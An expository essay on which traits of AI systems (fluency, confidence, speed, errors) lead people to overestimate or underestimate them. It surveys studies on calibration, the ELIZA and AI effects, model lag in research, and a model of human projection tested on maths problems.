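# Which traits of AI systems make people overestimate or underestimate what they can do

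## What it means to overestimate or underestimate an AI system

People usually judge what an AI system can do without having correct answers to check it against. They guess how well it will do on further tasks from how fast it replies, how well its replies read, how sure it sounds and where it goes wrong. A person overestimates the system if the guess is higher than its measured performance on those tasks, and underestimates it if the guess is lower. Someone who overestimates a system may pass on its answer unchecked, and someone who underestimates it may spend an afternoon on work it would have done well in a minute.

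### Capability, reliability and judged capability

Capability is what a system can do on a specified kind of task under specified conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds when it repeats that kind of task. Judged capability is a person's estimate of how well the system will do. The person may state this estimate as a percentage or reveal it through a choice, such as handing the system a task.

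Capability is easy to confuse with reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task in two sets of tests, one of web research and file handling, the other of simulated customer service. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Two models can therefore both average 80% but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same 80% of tasks and the other solves each task four times in five, only the first is predictable. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability did. These results come from only two sets of tests, but the distinction between capability and reliability doesn't depend on them. Someone who has seen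 a system succeed once has learned something about what it can do, but very little about how reliably it can do it.

It follows that "people overestimate AI" is not yet a claim that anyone can check. It needs a kind of task, a particular model with its settings, and a date. Research papers often leave these out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category, and only 18.4% of the full-text papers give the date of the evaluation. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, with no tools, no web search and no extended reasoning, which reaches the newspapers as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A reader who thinks that a current model diagnoses well would then seem to overestimate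 it, on evidence about a different system. (The audit compares claims with the models behind them. It does not show that the claims are false.)

### The jagged profile

Even for a given model and date, what an AI system can do varies by task in ways that are hard to judge. Researchers call AI systems' abilities jagged because the systems fail at some tasks that humans find easy and succeed at some that humans find hard. The description goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites as the most direct evidence of this pattern. AI improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

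*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models got 96 to 98% of the prompts right in a single try. When a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeats and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The results show that models have weak spots on easy tasks, but they overstate how often models fail at such tasks in general, because the paper used only starting prompts that at least one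 of five models had got wrong.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics, including the first construction of a non-sofic group. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, considered this to have been one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Someone who is certain that a leading model will read the neon sign correctly every time, and that no model could settle an open question in group theory, overrates AI on the first task and underrates it on the second. Human projection, the assumption that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, would produce both errors, which could cancel out in a survey that averaged them.

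### Calibration and discrimination

A user can misjudge an AI system in more than one way, even on a single kind of task. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right. A user who doesn't know the correct answers estimates the probability that each of the system's answers is right, giving the right ones 82% on average and the wrong ones 77%. The mean estimate is 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 77 = 80%, but the true rate is 60%, so the user overestimates the system by 20 points. This is an error of calibration, the agreement between estimated and actual rates of success. The user also makes an error of discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, because the average estimates for the two differ by only 5 points.

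Either fault can occur without the other. Someone who gave every answer 60% would get the average right but wouldn't know which four answers to distrust. Someone who gave each right answer 100% and each wrong one 90% would separate them perfectly but overestimate the system by 36 points. Advice to be more sceptical can therefore correct one fault and leave the other. If the first user takes 20 points off every estimate, the average becomes correct, but the wrong answers are still rated just 5 points below the right ones.

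*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both faults with models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted these estimates into bands, compared the mean estimate in each band with the share of answers that were correct, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its size. This score ignores the direction of each gap, so it cannot separate overestimation from underestimation, but the plotted estimates show that people mostly guessed too high on the multiple-choice questions. To measure discrimination, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one.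 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so those probabilities contained usable information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

The size of the overestimate should be interpreted cautiously, because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which lowered accuracy to between 50 and 63%. Participants whose experience came from easier questions would understandably have started with estimates that were too high. Their poor discrimination between correct and incorrect answers is harder to explain this way.

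### What studies measure

People's estimates of a system's accuracy are especially useful because they are on the same scale as its performance. If a person estimates 80% and the system scores 60%, the person has overestimated it by 20 percentage points. Many studies use other measures, most of which combine judged capability with something else.

Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) rated on a seven-point scale whether they would trust a system to make similar judgments. Such ratings can show that one group trusts a system more than another does, but not that either group trusts it too much, because no success rate corresponds to a five out of seven. We also can't be sure from a trust rating what people will do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, meaning whether people act on a system's output in each case. Reliance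 is too high when people accept errors and too low when they refuse good output. In the interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, which was available at two in the morning, although it was "terrible at math".

One way to measure what people expect of an AI system is to have them bid money to use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, let 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it, with a prize of 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price rather than their bid, so they had no reason to bid less than the chance was worth to them. In principle, a bid can be converted into a probability, since a person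 who is indifferent to risk and thinks success is 54% likely should bid 27 cents. The mean bid was 27 cents among people who had seen the tool succeed nine times in ten. Taken literally, this means they badly underestimated it. But they may instead have disliked the gamble or doubted their own skill at writing the prompt, and a bid alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Two measures in the same experiment gave different results. Some participants saw the tool fail on simple diagrams and others saw it fail on complex ones. Failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more, according to their survey answers, but the two groups' bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ reliably. These results are compatible because the survey asked about AI in general ("Using AI increases my productivity"), whereas the bids concerned one tool and one kind of diagram. Bids for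 a weekly subscription, which *PRISM-X* (2026) collected for each of four models, are broader still because they also reflect how much a person expects to use the model.

Delegation, the choice to hand a task over, is closer to ordinary life but harder to interpret. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI on simple tasks more often than others predicted, but it saved them no significant time. They may have overestimated how much it would help or used it out of habit. Money also affects how often people turn to AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when they could earn money for accuracy, although the advice came from the same system.

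People can also misjudge how well they work with a tool, rather than the tool itself. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had saved them time, when they had actually worked 19% more slowly. Programmers could overestimate the benefit in this way even if they knew exactly how often the tools' code was correct.

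Continued use and preference votes are the least direct measures of how accurate people think a system is. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation, but people may keep a chatbot because they enjoy its manner. Preference votes come from arenas, websites where a user sees two anonymous answers and picks the better one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. Answers with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary won more often, and adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more. Comparisons with outside tests did not support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, and a longer or better organised answer may really be better. Further evidence is therefore needed to show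 that voters misjudged what a model can do.

### The traits and the judges

A salient trait is a feature of a system's behaviour that people notice and treat as a sign of ability. Anyone using a chatbot can observe four of them. Speed is how quickly the answer arrives, either all at once or by streaming, where text appears on screen as the system writes it. Fluency is how smooth and easy to read the answer is, whether or not it is correct. Confidence is how sure the wording sounds, which may not match the probability the model assigns to the answer. Errors are the most direct evidence of performance, but people can misread them too. In algorithm aversion, people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it performs better than the human alternative. Several of these traits also encourage anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a nonhuman system.

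How much people rely on such signs should depend on what else they can check. Lay users can often check very little. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants who had seen GPT-3.5's answers got 51% right, against 52% for the model, and when participants overruled a model they did slightly worse than it had. Experts can test answers within their own field, but an expert in group theory, for example, may not know how language models fail. Journalists are in a different position because their readers seldom see the original test, and cannot tell which model was tested if the story leaves out its name.

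### Why a measured gap can close or reverse

All these judgements are hard to keep current because models improve faster than researchers publish. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) compared each study's date with the release date of the newest model family each study named. By the second quarter of 2026, the mean lag was 6.08 quarters, about a year and a half. Researchers do switch to newer models, but not fast enough to keep up. If they had kept to the 2023 mix of models, the lag would have been nearly 11 quarters.

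Gringras and Salahshoor found a similar lag across several fields. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, on an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart. Among papers that state when testing took place, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Dates that the auditors had to infer may inflate the larger number, or researchers who record dates may also choose models more carefully.

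When a new model replaces the one studied, a published finding about misjudgement can end up with the wrong sign, as well as becoming less precise. In the earlier example, a user expects 80% from a system that scores 60%. If its successor scores 90% and the user's opinion stays the same, an overestimate of 20 points becomes an underestimate of 10. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, provides a partial example. Its website used to state that people, at 83.7%, beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but the team has since struck out that statement. The human figure is based on nine participants, so the exact point at which models caught up means little. Still, anyone who had always thought the best models could match ordinary people on these questions went from wrong to right without changing their mind.

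Old experiments still have some value. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audits 40 publications, whose newest named model was typically about nine months old at publication, and separates what a study measured at the time from what it implies about the present. A finding that people give longer explanations more credit may well hold for newer models, but the number of points by which those people were wrong is specific to the model and questions tested.

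## The case that people overrate AI and the case that they underrate it

Alan Turing had noticed the beginnings of both the argument that people overrate AI and the argument that they underrate it by 1948, long before today's systems existed. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a report from that year in which Turing wrote that someone playing chess against a machine gets a definite feeling of facing something alive. He also wrote that people have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in an object whose behaviour they can explain and predict. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules.

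### From good language to good thought

The standard example of people overrating AI is ELIZA, an MIT program that held typed conversations in English. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program looks for keywords in the user's sentence, splits the sentence around the highest-ranking one and fits the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it drops the opening words, changes "you" to "I" and "me" to "you", and adds "What makes you think" to the front. The reply, "What makes you think I hate you", reads like a therapist's question, although the program has no information about what hating someone involves.

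Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users supplied most of the understanding they saw in it. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist knows about boats and has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users assumed the same of the program, and so credited it with knowledge and reasoning. According to Korducki, writing for History.com, Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. In 1976 Weizenbaum recalled that brief exposure to the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

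Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. That definition concerns what users think is going on inside the program. It doesn't yet amount to overestimation, because these anecdotes don't record how often users thought ELIZA would give good advice. (The secretary may simply have wanted privacy for what she typed.)

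Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, supply the step from an impression of mind to an estimate of ability. They describe a common fallacy, that whatever is good at language must also be good at thinking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Among people, fluent language normally comes with knowledge and reasoning, so listeners treat it as a sign of them.
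2. Getting the form of language right and using language to deal with the world are different abilities, and a system can have the first without the second.
3. Training a model to predict words gives it the first ability but not necessarily the second.
4. People who judge a model by its fluency will therefore credit it with knowledge and reasoning that it may lack.

Mahowald and colleagues call the first ability formal linguistic competence. It includes choosing "are" rather than "is" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep". The second, functional linguistic competence, also takes reasoning, world knowledge and social skill. The two can be separate in people. The brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond to arithmetic or logic, and some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still play chess. Older models also showed a gap between the two. GPT-2 continued "The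 meaning of life is" with text that was grammatical but made little sense, ending with the remark that "people are just machines".

The brain evidence is less decisive than it looks. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in the brain do not show that language and thought develop separately. A model also need not divide the work as a brain does, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) investigates whether it does. But the argument depends only on the two abilities being separable in a machine, and GPT-2's output is enough to show that they are.

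In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues had argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a language model strings word forms together by probability, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the coherence they find in the text. This is a stronger claim than that of Mahowald and colleagues, who hold that a fluent sentence may or may not reflect an underlying ability, which has to be tested for.

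Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that when a person performs one sophisticated task, we may assume they can perform many others, but that this assumption fails for machines. The uneven abilities of current models support him. By the same reasoning, a machine's failure at one task is also weak evidence about how it will do on others.

Researchers can also read too much into evidence about AI. A widely shared finding that a simple statistical model could recover the coordinates of places from a language model's internal activity encouraged the idea that language models learn maps of the world. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) fed noisy coordinates, mixed with random numbers, into a small untrained neural network and could still recover a rough map from its activity. A recoverable map is therefore poor evidence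 of understanding, although the experiment does not show how well the language model would answer questions about geography.

In the 2026 Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that people overrate AI. He imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. Patients would find this doctor convincing until they learned where the knowledge came from. Quattrociocchi calls the corresponding error with AI, mistaking plausible wording for truth, "epistemia". In one experiment, his team asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources. Even when the models reached conclusions similar to people's, their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people drew on facts and past events.

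### Can a fluent system lack the ability its text suggests?

ELIZA and GPT-2 show that it can. How often this happens with current systems is less clear, because only some of the failings listed in earlier work still apply. In the April 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues called functional competence "patchy" and included formal reasoning among the weak areas. That example is out of date, given how well AI systems do mathematics as of August 2026. Their competence is still patchy, though, as the leading models' mistakes on Google DeepMind's elementary prompts show.

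Quattrociocchi writes that a model cannot check its output against the world, and that it can tell reliable claims from unreliable ones only by analogy to earlier language. The first part is wrong as a statement about capability, because models with web search can look a claim up, and coding agents can run their programs and read the test results. On the second part, even the older models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had internal probabilities that distinguished right answers from wrong ones well above chance. Quattrociocchi could answer that all of this is still pattern-matching, but that is a claim about how a model arrives at its answers. A person who expects good answers from a system that gives them has not overestimated its performance.

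Fluency could still lead people to overrate AI for a narrower reason, which is that it may be weaker evidence of knowledge in a model than in a person. According to Mahowald and colleagues, models' grammatical ability seems to have levelled off at a high level, so weak models now write as smoothly as strong ones, and wrong answers can read as well as right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people who know a subject can explain it smoothly, and 30% of people who don't. A listener who is 60% confident that a speaker knows the subject should become 82% confident after a smooth explanation, because 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 0.82. Now suppose that a model writes smoothly in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. Someone who is 60% confident that the model is right should become only 60.2% confident after reading a smooth answer. If they judged the model as they would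 a person, they would end up about 22 points too confident. Experiments would be needed to find out whether readers actually do this.

According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think ELIZA is a poor guide to modern systems because the impression of talking to an agent fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with large language models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that better performance might just strengthen the ELIZA effect. This is a good reply about empathy or understanding, which a smooth conversation can suggest without proving. It is weaker about ability, because a system that keeps giving correct answers on varied tasks provides evidence of ability that ELIZA could not.

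### The AI effect and anthropocentric bias

The AI effect is the tendency to stop believing that a task requires intelligence once machines can do it. Gonçalves treats it as the counterpart of the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum described a very similar reaction on the first page of his paper. Once someone explains a program's inner workings, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks "I could have written that" and reclassifies the program as a curio. He hoped to change people's minds about ELIZA in this way, and the change was justified.

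Those who think people underrate AI object that observers also dismiss programs that don't deserve it. According to Gonçalves, Turing was happy with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until critics in 1949 dismissed it as bound by rules and pointed to mastery of language instead. Now that models have mastered language too, Gonçalves asks who would have claimed beforehand that using it requires no intelligence.

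In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, lists their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. In February 2026 the researchers judged that the leading models had met the first two. The solutions to major open problems that followed in August belong in the third, at least for mathematics. Chen and colleagues also regard hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" as dogma rather than science.

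A sceptic can answer that changing one's mind about a task is often just learning. Programs turned out to be able to play chess well by searching through possible moves, a method of little use in conversation. Skill at chess was therefore a poor sign of general ability, and anyone who kept crediting chess programs with such ability would have overrated them. The AI effect is also distinct from underestimation. A person may deny that a chess program is intelligent and still predict correctly that it will beat every grandmaster. The denial leads to an underestimate only if the person then expects AI to fail at the next task.

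Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid this difficulty because they discuss particular abilities rather than intelligence. They use "anthropocentric bias" to mean holding models to human standards without a good reason. One form, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a method because humans don't use it. A method should instead be judged by how general it is. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if people add differently, but a model with a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it has no way to handle a new one. By this standard, Quattrociocchi's news experiment would need cases in which the models' method led to worse ratings than the human one.

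The other form is auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers question a model's successes much more readily than its failures, partly from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. Together with the AI effect, this gives an argument for underrating:

1. When a machine succeeds, observers discount the success because they can explain the method or because it isn't the human one.
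2. When a machine fails, observers take the failure at face value, even if poor instructions, too little computing time or an outdated version caused it.
3. Estimates that people form in this way will be too low.

### Does failure on a trick question show that an ability is missing?

A strange error does not by itself show that a system lacks an ability. Cognitive scientists separate competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction to image classifiers, which at the time made bizarre errors such as labelling an overturned school bus a snowplow. He drew comparisons from psychology. Infants, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently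 do expect things to fall, and drop their toys because of poor motor control.

A chimpanzee that doesn't speak might likewise have the ability for language but the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that the ability itself was missing. In both cases, researchers found out whether the ability was there by removing the obstacle and testing again.

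Language models permit the same kind of test, and Millière and Rathkopf describe several. One study had found that people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. In a second case, an experimental model needed more computing time to correctly fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few processing steps, but after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

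Some cases are harder to settle. Models could continue letter patterns in the ordinary alphabet but did worse when researchers scrambled it. Critics inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models of that period did badly without running code. People can reasonably disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or an obstacle to showing it. But if defenders can excuse every failure, the claim that models have hidden competence becomes as hard to refute as the claim of a sceptic who revises it after each success. An excuse should count only if models succeed without the supposed obstacle.

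People can also overrate humans when comparing them with AI. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The nine human participants who answered SimpleBench's trick questions missed about one in six, but few people would conclude from this that they lacked common sense.

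For someone deciding whether to use a system, its performance under ideal conditions matters less than its performance under the conditions they will have. If a model scores 40% when it answers at once and 90% when it has time to reason, a user of the quick setting is right to expect 40%, but would be wrong to expect the same from the slower setting.

### Old, free and badly prompted models

A popular argument for the underrating view is that most people judge AI by its weaker, free versions. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Willison (2023), used to ask audiences how many of them had used the free version of ChatGPT, and almost every hand went up. Almost no hands went up when he asked about GPT-4, the better model. Mollick suspected that OpenAI's decision to give away the "bad" AI kept most people from seeing why a minority found AI so important. The models have changed since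 then, but most users still don't pay. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), put their share at 90% or more.

A free product can also lag behind the paid ones by years. In April 2026 Willison noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" in social media videos while OpenAI's best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Karpathy wrote that coding has progressed fast because developers can check code automatically with tests, which makes it well suited to training by reward, and because it is worth more to business customers. If he is right, people who ask mainly for help with writing will see less of the progress, and may still underestimate AI even if they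 pay for a better model.

Bad prompting can hide ability in a similar way, as Lampinen's result with a few examples shows. A user who gives up after one vague question has tested the model under poor conditions.

But the evidence for this argument consists of shows of hands and subscription figures, not people's estimates of what AI can do, which might be accurate for the models they use. Evans explains light use differently. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, and Evans suspects that this is a way to avoid admitting a lack of clear demand. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a week may have judged it correctly and have little use for it. The best models of late 2026 also still fail some elementary prompts, so not every silly mistake comes from an old version.

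Voice mode can also lead people to overestimate AI. Willison thinks that people expect the AI they can talk to to be the smartest one, so they may trust voice mode too much. Users who see it fail may instead underestimate the best models by assuming that those would fail too. Evans expects advertising to help OpenAI pay for giving free users its latest models. If those users' estimates of AI stayed low even then, it would show that lack of access was not the main cause.

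### Where the two sides disagree

The two arguments are more compatible than their supporters tend to suggest. The same person can be too impressed by a smooth answer and too put off by a silly mistake, and the theory of human projection predicts errors in both directions. The sides disagree about which traits matter most. Those who think people overrate AI say that smooth wording and a sure tone raise estimates too much, while those who think people underrate it say that one odd error lowers estimates even for tasks on which it has little bearing. Neither argument clearly predicts the effect of speed, since a quick reply could look like mastery or carelessness.

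The two sides also disagree about how experience with AI affects people's estimates. Weizenbaum expected that explaining a program would stop people from overrating it, but Turing's remark about predictable machines implies that people who know the rules may underrate the machine. Mollick and Karpathy expect people to raise their estimates after using the best models. On their view, any gap between AI staff and the public exists mostly because of what the public hasn't seen, whereas someone worried about overrating would suspect that the staff are too enthusiastic. Freire and colleagues give a reason to doubt that use alone corrects people's estimates, because a better system may also be more convincing.

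Whether overrating or underrating AI does more harm depends on the task. Suppose that a correct answer saves an hour and an unnoticed wrong one loses three. Using the system without checking then saves time on average only if it is right more than 75% of the time. Someone who expects 80% from a system that scores 60% will use it and lose an average of 36 minutes per task. Someone who expects 60% from a system that scores 90% will refuse it and miss out on saving the same amount. If a wrong answer loses only one hour, the threshold falls to 50%. Both people would then be right to use the system, and neither would lose time by misjudging it.

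Quattrociocchi is thinking of law and medicine, where an unnoticed mistake can do far more harm than the loss of three hours. Underrating AI can also do serious harm, and not only by leading people to reject good answers. Karpathy's other example of what the paid coding model could do was finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in computer systems. An organisation that thinks current models can't do this may not hurry to install security updates.

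## The view that people judge AI by what humans find hard

If a colleague gets a simple sum wrong, we doubt the rest of their arithmetic, and if they solve a very hard problem, we expect them to manage the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI systems in the same way, even though an AI system may fail on quite different tasks from the ones humans find hard. They call this human projection.

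### How one answer changes the estimate

The model assumes that people think of ability as test designers do. A person assumes that an AI system has one level of ability within a domain such as mathematics, and that its chance of success rises with this ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Since almost anyone can pass an easy task and few can pass a hard one, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability and passing a hard task is strong evidence of high ability.

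Projection enters through the difficulty. The person knows how hard a task is for humans but has only a vague idea of how hard it is for the AI, and so uses a mixture of the two:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Dreyfuss and Raux derive the mixture by assuming that people start with human difficulty as their guess and then receive a noisy hint about the truth. The noisier the hint, the closer λ is to 1, so people who know little about a system should project the most.

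An example with invented figures shows how projection affects beliefs. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be able or weak. An able system passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak system passes 70% and 20%. If the system fails an easy task, the probability that it is able is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 14% by Bayes' rule. If it fails a hard task, the probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 33%.

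If a task's difficulty for humans doesn't affect how well the system does, an able system might have an 85% chance of passing any task and a weak one a 60% chance. A failure on any task should then lower the probability that the system is able from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40) = 27%.

| What the person sees | Belief in "able" if human difficulty matters | Belief in "able" if it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
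| Failure on an easy task | 14% | 27% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 27% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 59% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 59% |

Someone who uses the middle column when the right-hand one is correct will be too discouraged by failures on easy tasks and too impressed by successes on hard ones. Before seeing any answers, they will also expect the system to pass 82.5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, when the right expectation is 72.5% for both. These errors all come from their assumption about difficulty, since their arithmetic is correct.

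### Predictions for 414 maths problems

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty was a poor guide to AI performance. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adult participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the participants. It missed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including the easiest. The model is long out of date, and Dreyfuss and Raux present this result as an example of a mismatch rather than a description of AI in general.

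In the main experiment, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. They earned a little more if their estimates were accurate. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen human. The estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while its accuracy hardly changed. People overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the mean estimate was 80%, only two points below ChatGPT's true score.

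When the share of humans who failed a problem was ten points higher, participants lowered their estimates by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and by about 6.6 for a human. People may only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or they may have thought it was better at maths and so less affected by a problem's difficulty. In support of the second explanation, the most optimistic tenth of those judging humans lowered their estimates by only 3.5 points. But that group is small and selected, so its results can't show how completely people project.

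Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people learn from a single answer. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one of the hardest problems, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then estimated again. As predicted, a success raised estimates more if the problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more if the problem was easy. The regression results imply that this difference between hard and easy problems was about 13 points for successes but only about 5 for failures, even though "silly mistakes" get most of the attention in popular discussion. Success on a hard problem may have had the stronger effect because people also generalise directly between similar problems, and the problem they had to predict was hard too.

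### Why the model predicts all-or-nothing adoption

If ability is a single number, whoever is better at one kind of task must be better at every kind. A firm that believes this might start by giving an AI system only the hard tasks. If the AI does better than the human staff, the firm concludes that it is more able and gives it the easy tasks too. If the AI does worse, the firm concludes that it is less able and stops using it altogether. Either way, the firm won't keep using AI for only one kind of task, even if that would be the most profitable choice.

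Dreyfuss and Raux prove this for a firm that projects completely. They look for stable choices, which economists call Berk-Nash equilibria. A choice is stable if it is best given the firm's beliefs, and if no other beliefs the firm is able to hold would fit the resulting evidence better. Using no AI is always stable, because a pessimistic firm then never sees evidence that could change its mind. Using AI for everything is stable if its combined performance is good enough. In their model, when the technology improves over time, the firm adopts AI later than it should and then uses it too widely.

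A firm could watch an AI system do worse than people at easy tasks and still keep using it for them. Suppose that humans succeed at 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeds at 66% of both. The firm's model does not allow for equal success on both kinds, so the firm looks for the ability level that best fits the overall results. With the Rasch model, a standard formula for scoring tests, the best fit implies that the AI succeeds at about 90% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones. These rates have the correct sum (90 + 42 = 66 + 66), but the rate for easy tasks is too high and the rate for hard tasks is too low. As a result, the AI appears to beat humans at both. A firm that kept separate tallies for easy and hard tasks would see that the AI does worse than humans at the easy ones, with 66% success against 78%.

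An experiment with the same success rates tested whether people keep such tallies. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI, and after each choice saw whether the one they chose had succeeded. Problems that were easy for humans had blue borders, and hard ones had green borders. Participants then chose who should do ten more problems of each colour. For some participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and example answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the instructions called the AI a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms, which Dreyfuss and Raux expected to reduce projection.

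At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best choice was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI, which 55% of the Morgan group did, compared with 73% of the black-box group. These figures come from only 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 had also shown less over-adoption with the black box, but no increase in the best choice. Many people in that sample had misjudged which problems humans found hard, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school for the second sample. The framing changed several features at once, so it is impossible to tell whether the name, the typing or the wording mattered. It also lowered people's initial expectations, although the difference in over-adoption remained after adjustment for those expectations.

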